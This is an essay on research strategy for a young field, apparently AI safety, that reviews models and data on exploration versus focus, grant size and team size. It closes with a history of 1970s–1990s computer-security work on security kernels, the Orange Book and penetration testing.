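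If all researchers see each other's results, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead the whole field to abandon it at once. Nobody is then using it, so no new data can correct the mistake. If each researcher hears from only a few colleagues, some will miss the bad results and keep using the method, and their later successes can persuade the others to return to it. However, a sparsely connected field takes longer to reach the right answer.

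Zollman's real-world example is research on peptic ulcers. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, work for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. The case fits the model only loosely, since Palmer's error came from his stain, not from an unlucky random sample. But as in the model, a misleading result led almost everyone to stop collecting the evidence that would have exposed the error.

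Stubbornness can also keep a field from settling too early, because a few bad results won't move researchers who start out with very strong opinions. But Zollman found that strong opinions and poor communication together are worse than either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long. He concluded in 2010 that variety should last long enough to stop people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents agreement (quoted in the entry *transient diversity* on Concept Cartography, a website of definitions).

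*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) retested the model under a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only where learning is hard. The benefit shrinks with more researchers, larger batches of data, or a bigger difference between the methods. A young safety field has few people and noisy evidence, so it may be closer to the hard case, but its researchers can't easily check. Telling them to share less would be risky, since they may not have the problem it is meant to solve.

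Gentler methods can also preserve variety. Jingyi Wu, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compared simulated researchers who copy the best solution they can see with others who copy any solution better than their own. The second group kept more approaches in use for a while, and so surveyed more of them before settling, as long as its members did not copy one another too often.

### A research world built from language models

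The simulated researchers in these models follow a few fixed rules. *Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replaced them with language models that choose topics, submit papers, review each other's submissions and apply for grants over ten simulated years. Researchers pay for each year of work from a budget, and those who run out of money leave.

Jin and colleagues gave the researchers three strategies. Explorers jump to distant topics, exploiters continue with what they know, and cautious explorers often try something new but close to their expertise. All three started with the same funding and reputation.

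| | Explorers | Cautious explorers | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 29.8% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Chance of at least one paper in the top tenth by citations | 62% | 84% | 81% |
| Still active in year ten | 41% | about 53% | about 53% |

Jin and colleagues tested the effect on the whole field by running ten sets of worlds that differed only in their mix of strategies. They scored diversity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that researchers are spread evenly over every topic. Worlds full of cautious explorers scored 0.11 higher than worlds full of exploiters, and ended with 8.5 more active topics on average.

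Worlds full of explorers began with the widest spread of topics but lost it as explorers ran out of money and left. Over the ten years, they were slightly less diverse than the cautious worlds, by an average of less than 0.02 a year on the same scale. This gap is weak evidence that cautious exploration is better for a field than bold exploration.

The simulated scientists also do no research of their own. Each picks an existing paper that fits its chosen topic, and the reviewers see only the title, abstract and topics. The low acceptance rate for explorers therefore shows how language models rate papers under these rules, not whether distant ideas are more often wrong. A simulation like this can show that a particular set of rules is enough to drive explorers out, even when everyone starts out equal, but not how often that happens in real science or how many explorers a field should have.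 Data on actual careers and grants are better evidence on those questions.

### Who supports the unpopular work?

In the 100-person example, a lone researcher could benefit from switching to the less promising method because the first few people working on it made the most difference. That changes when a method needs a minimum amount of effort to make progress. Kitcher modeled this case with an S-shaped curve.

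Suppose the favorite has at most a 60% chance of working, the underdog has at most a 30% chance, and only one of them can work. Each needs 30 people to reach its maximum. With all 100 researchers on the favorite, the field has a 60% chance of success. A split of 67 to 33 would raise that to 90%. Prize-seekers would have no reason to abandon this split once they reached it, but they wouldn't reach it by moving one at a time. The first person to leave the favorite would cut their own chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%. If eight people left together, they would each be slightly better off.

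Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. If everyone needed for a method works in one laboratory, its director can decide alone to give the method a full trial. A funder could do the same by paying for a complete team.

The team would also need protection from ordinary productivity measures. At a range of ten squares in Thoma's simulation, extractors discovered more than four times as much value per round as explorers, even though the mixed group did best. An evaluator who ranked individuals by output would cut the explorers first. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may compensate for this, and some people enjoy doing something new.

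A researcher's willingness to go deep may not be enough for the field to benefit. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. He persisted for years, and the authorities eventually fined him. Antibiotics were the right treatment, but he could not get his results published and had no colleagues to test them, so the rest of the field learned almost nothing from him.

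## What do data on research productivity show?

Data on papers, careers and grants show how researchers who explored have fared outside simulations. The data cover millions of researchers, but nearly all the studies measure success by citations, and few can separate the effect of exploring from the traits of the people who choose to explore.

### Moving often and moving far

Physicists tend to change topic over a career without leaving their branch of physics. *Explore with caution* (Aleta, Meloni and colleagues, 2019) compared the topics of about 181,000 authors in their first and last years of activity, using papers published in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1980 and 2006. When physics was divided into 69 areas, the most common result was an almost complete change of topics, and the second most common was almost no change. When it was divided into ten branches, most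 authors finished in the branch where they had started. Authors active for less than four years mostly kept their topics, perhaps because doctoral students work on their supervisors' problems.

Aleta and colleagues did not measure whether moving between areas helped researchers. Their data are also an imperfect description of how researchers move. In 1995, the classification dropped the area whose authors seemed most eager to explore, so anyone working in it had to start using other codes.

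Other studies do measure outcomes, and papers far from their authors' earlier work seem to have less impact. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with those its authors had cited before. Papers that stayed closest to earlier work reached the top 5% by citations about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for those that moved farthest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over five decades.

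Researchers who leave a field may already be struggling in it, so their later work might have less impact even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at moves prompted by outside events. Retractions pushed some researchers away from work they had relied on, and the COVID-19 pandemic drew others into a new subject. In both cases, larger moves were associated with lower impact, so moving probably causes at least part of the difference.

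Earlier studies had disagreed about whether switching topics helps or hurts. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the disagreement to the fact that some studies counted how often scientists switch, while others measured how far they move. A physicist who takes up a neighboring topic in every second paper switches more often than one who writes nine papers on acoustics and then one on lasers, but doesn't move as far.

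Yang and colleagues measured how often scientists change topics and how far they move. Frequency is the share of a scientist's papers that include at least one area missing from the previous five. Distance is how far each paper's topics are, on average, from those of the previous five. Two topics count as close if papers often combine them or link them to the same other topics. The main sample was 25,245 physicists, each with at least ten papers, and the results also held for 62,316 chemists and about 1.2 million biomedical researchers.

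Physicists who frequently switched topics had fewer citations, but successful physicists were also less likely to switch, so the low citation counts may have preceded the switching. Among physicists with similar records in their first ten years, the relationship almost vanished. When the researchers also controlled for early output, field, starting year and how far apart the topics were, frequent switching predicted more citations later, while switching to distant topics predicted fewer.

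Physicists who moved often but not far did best, though they made up only 14% of the sample. They received up to 19% more citations per later paper than physicists who moved rarely but far (95% confidence interval about 13% to 25%), and about 10% more than all the other physicists in the sample.

Physicists who switched after ten years from rare, long moves to frequent, short ones received 34% more citations per paper than similar colleagues who did not change, and those who switched the other way received 26% fewer. This is suggestive, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that the switch caused the difference, because a new policy or a shift in demand could change both a scientist's habits and their citations.

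The three studies are compatible. A physicist can reach a completely different area through a series of short moves, as many did in the data of Aleta and colleagues, without ever making the kind of long move that Hill and colleagues found to carry a penalty. Short moves probably work better because researchers can keep using most of what they already know. A field should still allow long moves, because if nobody's expertise is close to an important problem, somebody has to make one despite the penalty.

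### Exploring first, then focusing

The order of exploration and focus also seems to matter. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful work, which for scientists means papers cited many times within ten years of publication.

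To measure how widely a scientist's work was spread, Liu and colleagues used a rescaled form of entropy:

H = −[Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ] / ln n

Here n is the number of papers in a period and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. For ten papers, H is 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.30 if they are split evenly between two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

Scientists' topics were more varied before a hot streak, and less varied during it, than in the same careers with the start of the streak moved to a random point. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when a scientist switched from exploration to focus. This is a relative increase, so a baseline chance of 10% would rise to about 12%. Exploration that did not lead to focus was associated with a below-baseline chance of a hot streak, as was focus that did not follow exploration. Artists and directors showed the same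 pattern.

The chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on an unusually wide range of topics before a late hot streak on electrospray ionization, a method for studying large molecules. He won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2002.

A promising discovery could cause both the focus and the success, because a scientist who makes one has good reason to stay with it. The finding therefore doesn't show that deliberately exploring and then narrowing down will produce a hot streak. However, Liu and colleagues found that scientists tended not to settle on the topic they had explored most recently, or on the most cited or most popular one, which suggests some deliberation. Their measure ignores how far apart the topics are, so the exploration before a hot streak may have consisted of short moves like those Yang and colleagues found to be successful.

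### Small teams and large teams

Scientists in the same data tended to explore in small teams and to work in larger ones once a hot streak had begun. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) used more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to argue that small teams are generally better at opening up new directions. If they are, people who want breadth in a field should support many small teams. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2019, which covered 65 million works according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

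Their main measure is the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later papers nearly always cite the paper instead of the work it drew on, while a score near −1 means that they nearly always cite it alongside that work.

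By this measure, papers became steadily less disruptive with each additional author. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject matter, so differences between the people who join small and large teams don't explain most of it.

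However, the index may penalize papers with more references, and papers by large teams usually have more. Suppose a paper has F = 70, B = 30 and R = 100, so that D is 0.2. If the paper had cited a few more well-known works, 20 of the 70 might have moved from F to B and R might have risen to 300. D would then be 0, although the paper's contribution would be the same.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams appear more disruptive because they cite fewer references. Using a dataset of about 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. By that measure, larger teams were more disruptive in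 all four scientific domains studied and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

A reply published the same month, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), shows that the new index almost never classifies a highly cited paper as building on earlier work. Wu also led the original study. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400, at most 400 later papers can cite both, so at least 600 must cite the paper without the reference. The paper's score against that reference is then at least (600 − 400) / 1,000, or 0.2, however closely the two are related. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one.

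Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, in a sample of 9.4 million articles. Papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% with the lowest disruption scores. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, because papers with several authors could also be over-represented among the highest scores.

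The small-team advantage is therefore too uncertain to guide funding. It also did not appear consistently in computing and engineering, the disciplines closest to AI safety, possibly because the database of papers left out conference proceedings. Funders might not benefit from the advantage even if it is real. Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies.

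### Many small grants or a few large ones

The evidence on grant size is easier to interpret. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who received grants from the country's main science funder in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact (I) depends on funding (F) as follows:

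I = aF^b

Doubling one researcher's grant multiplies that person's impact by 2^b, while giving a second, similar researcher the same grant doubles the total. Larger grants are the better choice only if b is greater than 1. The estimates of b imply these gains from doubling a grant:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 32% | 79% | 31% |
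| Citations to those papers | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the best paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Only one of the nine figures exceeds 100%, and that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 100%.

Concentrating money did not produce better top results either. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to have 58% more citations than an average grantee's best paper, but 14% fewer than the better of two average grantees' best papers. Grant size explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, so two people with average grants offered two chances at an exceptional result. Trying more options has the same advantage in the model of Moreno-Bote and colleagues.

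Fortin and Currie could not assign grants at random. Large grants would look more effective than they are if the funder gave more to researchers it expected to do well, and less effective if it gave more to those whose work was expensive. But researchers whose grants later grew did not predictably have more impact, which also suggests that the extra money did little.

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 publications. Most of the 24 with data on grant size and performance found that returns leveled off or diminished above some threshold, which varied by country and field. The literature is mainly North American and heavily biomedical, and 28 of the 92 publications were opinion pieces or similar short commentary.

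These findings don't support making grants as small as possible. In the Canadian data, impact seemed flat below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, although the sample was too small to confirm this. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members to reach critical mass, but finds no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that some advances depend on shared facilities, such as telescopes and supercomputers, that cost far more than an ordinary grant.

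The Canadian grants paid for supplies, fieldwork and students, but not for the professors' salaries. A researcher in a young field who lives entirely on a grant may not be able to do half as much with half the money. For such a field, the evidence favors spreading money among more people once each has enough for a serious attempt.

### Longer grants and room to fail

The strongest evidence that funders can encourage exploration comes from American biomedicine. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding elite scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gave scientists long appointments, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used shorter review cycles with deliverables set in advance, and was less forgiving of failure at renewal.

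Azoulay and colleagues compared changes in output over time between 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators and 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes but had not received the appointment, weighting the second group to resemble the first. They estimated that the HHMI program raised the number of papers by 39%, the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%, and the number of papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment by 35%. HHMI investigators were also more likely to take up new topics.

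This supports a limited causal claim. HHMI chose people it expected to flourish, and weighting can only correct for differences that appear in the data. The appointments also combined more money, time and freedom, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's size from those of its length. They offered research-active professors at 150 leading American institutions a hypothetical grant of random size and length, and asked how it would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their current projects, while smaller grants made them more likely to take up work less related to those projects.

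Because the grants were random, these differences are causal, but they reflect what professors said they would do. A change of 15–30% in the size or length of a grant shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

An extra year or two is therefore unlikely to make cautious researchers more exploratory, especially in a young field where few people have permanent jobs. The HHMI results may owe more to its tolerance of failure or its choice of researchers than to the length of its appointments.

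### What changes as fields grow

A field's age and size affect how much it gains from exploration. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to study how biomedical researchers look for relationships between chemicals. They built a network of chemicals, with a link for each published relationship, and inferred which links researchers preferred to test.

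Researchers mostly built knowledge around molecules that were already important, and they became more conservative over time. In simulations on part of the network, this strategy worked well at first but became inefficient as the network filled in. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would then have led to discoveries much faster.

These simulations suggest that a young field can stay close to its first successes for a while and should take more risks as it matures. That is nearly the opposite of the advice to survey first and focus later. But the simulations counted every new link as a discovery. In a safety field, a strategy that finds links quickly could still leave the most dangerous gap until last.

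Data on individual papers also show why researchers who need steady results are cautious about exploratory work. Aleta and colleagues summarize an earlier study of biomedical chemistry by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, which found that exploratory papers were more likely to go unnoticed but had a high impact when they succeeded.

Very large fields face a different problem, which is that citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that this concentration was greater in years when a field published more papers. The list of most-cited papers also changed less in those years. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received about 1.5% of citations when the field published around 10,000 papers a year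 and 5.7% when it published around 100,000.

Their explanation is that people who can't keep up with new papers fall back on well-known work. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since large fields may differ from small ones in other ways. Their finding that new papers in large fields are less disruptive also relies on the disputed index. A field of a few thousand people is probably too small to have this problem, because its members can still read much of each other's work. It could still settle early on a few famous papers for other reasons, and AI tools may make this more likely because, according to FQxI's *Risky Business*, they favor established fields over new ideas.

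Staying focused on one goal can also require more researchers over time to sustain the same rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of an outcome divided by the number of researchers working toward it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the paper's data, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

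These figures show a trend but not its cause. One explanation is that researchers take the easiest ideas first. The chip industry is also a success for depth, since it kept improving the same measure for half a century. But it could hire 18 times as many people, and a small field committed to one problem might not be able to do the same when progress slowed.

### Searching where the data are

Researchers may settle on a mediocre option only because they know more about it. Suppose five researchers can each pick one of five projects. One project is worth 10, another 6, and the other three 1 each. If nobody knows which is which and everyone picks at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one researcher finds the best project, and everyone can then switch to it.

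Now suppose a dataset reveals which project is worth 6. The other four are worth 3.25 on average, so each researcher is better off taking the known one. In the first round, they all do better than the 3.8 they would have averaged by picking at random. But if they all stay with that project, nobody ever finds the one worth 10.

Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero tested the streetlight effect in an online experiment (*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, 2024). Participants searched among projects of unknown value, and some received accurate data on one project. When that project was attractive but not the best, the data could lower individual payoffs by 17% and the chance of finding the best project by 54%. Because the experimenters controlled who saw the data, the study supports a causal claim about people playing this game.

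The researchers also studied genetics, where early data on a moderately promising gene may attract work that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They estimated that such data delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years. They call the genetics evidence suggestive because the genes with early data were not chosen at random.

Good information about one decent project can be harmful when there is none about its rivals. By contrast, people would leave a project if data showed it was worthless, and they could stop searching if the data covered the best one. A funder could reduce the danger by paying for rough measurements of several problems before paying for a precise measurement of one.

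### From citations to safety

Citations are a poor measure of safety. They show that other researchers found a paper useful or well known, but a safeguard can prevent accidents without inspiring many papers, and a paper can collect thousands of citations for a method that fails under attack. Yang and colleagues note that citations reward work that builds on existing knowledge, and that frequent short moves may not be the way to win a Nobel Prize. Citations therefore favor caution for reasons that have little to do with whether a line of research will work. They also take time to accumulate, so the ten-year counts that Liu and colleagues used would be useless for judging a field's most recent decade.

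The samples also overrepresent researchers who stayed in the field. Yang and colleagues began with 395,678 authors in the physics journals and kept only the 25,245 (about 6%) who had at least ten papers there. Some of the others published elsewhere, but some must have left research, possibly after an exploration that failed. A study of those who remained can't measure how risky exploring was. That risk matters for a young field that can't easily replace people who leave.

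The data also come mostly from mature fields, where journals, classifications and rival groups already exist. A physicist who moves to a neighboring area usually finds colleagues, textbooks and established methods. Someone who takes up a neglected safety problem may find none of these, so even a small change of topic could take a lot of work.

The streetlight effect is the finding most likely to carry over to a field of hundreds or a few thousand people. It requires only unequal information, which is common in a young field, and people who respond sensibly to it. The difficulty of moving to a distant subject should carry over too, because learning an unfamiliar subject takes time in a field of any size. Since nearly everyone in a young field has come from somewhere else, newcomers would probably do best to start with the safety problem closest to what they already know. Some problems would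 then have no newcomers with a related background, and a funder who wants them covered would have to pay people during the years they spend learning.

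## Did computer security gain more from focused proof work or from cataloguing flaws?

Computer security offers evidence about safety that citation counts can't, because around 1970 it was a young field with an adversary, and its researchers tried both strategies. One group worked mostly on a single idea, a small piece of software that would control all access to data and that mathematicians could prove correct. Others broke into systems, recorded how they did it, and sorted the flaws into types.

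### A survey, then a plan

The problem arose with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The US military wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machines, although not every user had clearance for all of it. In 1967 the Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to study the dangers and recommend safeguards.

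The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), was a broad survey of hardware, software, communication lines, terminals, staff and management. It ranked kinds of system by how hard they would be to secure, from the easiest, a machine that ran one job after another in a single room, to the hardest, a time-shared machine whose remote users could write their own programs. Few people outside the government read the report because officials classified it, even though everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library.

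Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate in computer science, complained that Ware's group listed problems but offered "almost nothing by way of solutions" (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). This was a little unfair. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the group had specified hardware for keeping users' programs apart and had called for regular break-in tests. But it had no plan for building a secure system.

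Schell commissioned one in 1972 from a panel organized by the consultant James P. Anderson. Anderson had served on Ware's task force, and the panel's chairman, Ted Glaser, had led the task force's technical group. So at least two of the people who chose what to concentrate on had helped make the survey.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) put the Air Force's data-processing costs at $347 million a year and estimated that the lack of secure shared machines had raised them by about 40%, or $100 million. For each type of system, it also estimated what various remedies would cost the Air Force and what an enemy would then have to spend to break in.

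| State of the system | Cost to the Air Force | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws patched | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | No way in |

By these figures, half a million dollars of patching would make a break-in only $5,000 more expensive. The panel had in mind a real case in which engineers responded to a successful break-in by spending 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes to a large operating system. A second team then broke in with less than a week's work. The last row of the table was only a hope, since nobody had yet built such a system.

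The plan is a famous example of a depth-first agenda, but it proposed spending more on exploration than on its main project, an $8 million program to design and build a prototype. The panel recommended about $29.6 million of work in total, and the largest part, almost $11 million, was for exploratory studies of subjects such as networks and new hardware.

### One small program that checks everything

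The panel built its plan around two of Schell's ideas, the reference monitor and the security kernel. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. A security kernel is the software part of a reference monitor.

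Existing systems failed these requirements badly. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or print anything, the program called on an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, most of which ran with that check switched off. A flaw anywhere in those instructions could expose everything. MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, built a demonstration kernel for the Air Force that had only about 1,000 instructions.

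A kernel also needs rules to enforce. Between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed the rules that became standard. The first, "no read up," prevents users and their programs from reading anything above the users' clearance. The second, "no write down," prevents a program that can read data at one level from writing to a lower one.

Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a text editor that a spy has altered. The editor runs with the officer's clearance, so the first rule lets it read a Secret file. It could then copy the contents into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. The second rule blocks that copy however the spy altered the editor, so nobody has to inspect it. The rule would also work against attacks that no one had thought of.

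Bell and LaPadula also proved that security, as they defined it, is inductive. If a system starts in a secure state and every permitted change leads to another secure state, the system is always secure. A designer therefore has to check each kind of change only once, instead of every possible sequence of changes.

### From prototypes to products

Schell's most ambitious attempt was Project Guardian, which aimed to rebuild the Multics operating system around a kernel. Multics was a time-sharing system from MIT and its industrial partners, and security was one of its original goals. Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that headquarters never fully funded the project. The project ended in 1976, early in the design phase.

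The defense research agency ARPA then paid for several smaller efforts. KVM put a kernel under an IBM system, and KSOS put one under Unix. Honeywell continued with SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that had begun as part of Guardian. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of its kernel before stopping. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) had funded PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, at the research institute SRI. After seven years, the project had a 400-page specification, and its report suggested the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system."

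Proving things about programs was extremely slow. One of the few early successes, a network device with just over 4,000 lines of code, implied a rate of two to six verified lines per working day. At that rate, a 50,000-line kernel would take 33 to 100 person-years to verify, and probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

By 1980, Stephen Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security work, wanted manufacturers to build secure systems as ordinary products, which a government center would grade. The center published its criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. The lowest grade, D, was for systems with little or no protection. Each higher grade added requirements to those of the grade below, and Lipner reports how many evaluations ended in each.

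| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, with records of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A machine-assisted proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

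Some products appear more than once, so the number of highly secure systems was even smaller than the table suggests.

Even A1 required a proof only of the design. A planned class A2, which would have extended the proof to the program itself, never became an official grade. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called a design-only proof nonsense, because it gives no reason to trust a program that may not follow the design. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving the code is pointless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved an entire system, its maker would have released several newer versions.

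SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal work. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, took seven years to get its A1 rating, five of them under evaluation. On another project of the period, the formal tasks needed for A1 added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software.

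The VAX security kernel came closest to a mass-market product. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype running in 1984, but full trials with outside users began only in late 1989. By then, newer computers were faster and cheaper than the one it ran on. The kernel also didn't support Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and many customers had replaced time-sharing with workstations. Export rules would have made it hard to sell even to close allies. Digital canceled the kernel in 1990.

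### What the model left out

Real systems needed exceptions to the two simple rules. A program that manages a printer, for example, has to read Top Secret documents and also handle unclassified ones, which breaks the second rule. Designers called such programs trusted subjects and exempted them. They then had to show that each one would not leak anything, even under attack, which increased the amount of software they had to verify. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of trusted code outside its kernel and another 10,000 inside it. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements, making it far larger than a kernel of 1,000 instructions.

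Programs could also pass information without writing it to a file. Suppose a Top Secret program and an unclassified one share an unclassified file, and the system blocks changes to the file while another program is reading it. The Top Secret program can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The unclassified program reads each signal by trying to write to the file and noting whether the attempt fails. At ten signals a second, a 56-bit encryption key would leak in under six seconds. Designers called these routes covert channels. Closing all of them proved impractical on shared machines because the fixes often slowed the system badly for legitimate users.

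The model also focused on secrecy, while banks cared more about stopping people from altering records. The model was hard to apply to networks too, because it was often unclear what should count as a user and what as a file. Blacker's developers repeatedly had to go back to first principles.

In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory questioned the definition of security in Bell and LaPadula's model. He described a hypothetical "System Z" that responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest level. With only one level, no program can read up or write down, so Bell and LaPadula's theorem holds even though everyone can read every secret. People still dispute whether this refutes the model, since its defenders can add a rule against changing labels. But the example shows how a correct proof can rest on a specification that omits something obvious.

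Some of the trouble was visible before the deep program began. Schaefer worked on ADEPT-50, a secure time-sharing system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. Each new file took on the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people allowed to see all of that material could open the file. Users kept creating files that they could not reopen. A later experiment with military email found that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula rules was almost unusable. More trials with ordinary users in the early 1970s might have revealed this problem at little cost.

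### A cautionary tale, or good work that nobody bought?

Lipner calls the history of the Orange Book a cautionary tale. He had served on Anderson's panel and was the manager who canceled the VAX kernel, so he was judging work he had helped to start. He credits the book's criteria with making manufacturers more aware of security and eventually leading to international cooperation on testing. But he thinks the criteria also led researchers into "blind alleys," including formal models of rules that most customers never wanted, and that the harm probably outweighed the good. Government customers were too small a market to change how companies built their products.

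He adds that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products that had passed an evaluation held up no better than the rest. This is strong evidence against the evaluations but only weak evidence against kernels, because 61 of the 76 evaluations in the table were in the three lowest classes, which required no kernel and no proof.

Schell and Paul Karger, who had broken into Multics together for the Air Force and later worked on secure kernels, saw the history differently. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) argues that Multics, despite the serious flaws they had found in it, was more secure than the systems on sale three decades later. It argues that few if any of the vulnerabilities of 2002 were fundamentally new, but that products still lacked many of the protections Multics had used. It suggests that people might be unwilling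 or unable to see the need for better technology.

The VAX kernel supports part of their case. Its developers were confident of an A1 rating, the outside trials went very well, and some of the developers believed there were enough buyers. So the engineers could build such systems, but a lack of customers ended the work.

However, the method was partly responsible for the commercial failure. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation took so long that secure products were expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper and newer ones, and the small market pushed prices up further. Even government agencies asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. A field that works on a fast-moving technology has to take delay into account when choosing its methods. The deep program had committed to the shared mainframe,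 and by the time it had a product, people were buying networked personal computers.

The Anderson panel had predicted in its second volume that processors would become cheap enough for each user to have one. It concluded that secure shared systems would still be necessary because people would keep sharing data. The panel was right, but the sharing moved to networks, where the model fitted poorly.

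It is also hard to say how secure the best of these systems were. An A1 rating meant that a system met the criteria, and so few were in use that there is little evidence of how they held up under real attack. Later projects, such as the seL4 kernel, extended proof to the code itself.

### Breaking in and taking notes

The broad line of work began with "tiger teams," groups of experts who tried to break into a system at its owner's request. Anderson's panel knew of none that had failed. The teams hoped their successes would persuade customers to pay for better designs, but Schaefer recalls that some clients refused to believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their machine, and others decided that no real attacker would go to so much trouble. Because there was no cheap fix, clients ordered his company to keep the flaws secret. Most wanted quick patches, which usually introduced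 new flaws.

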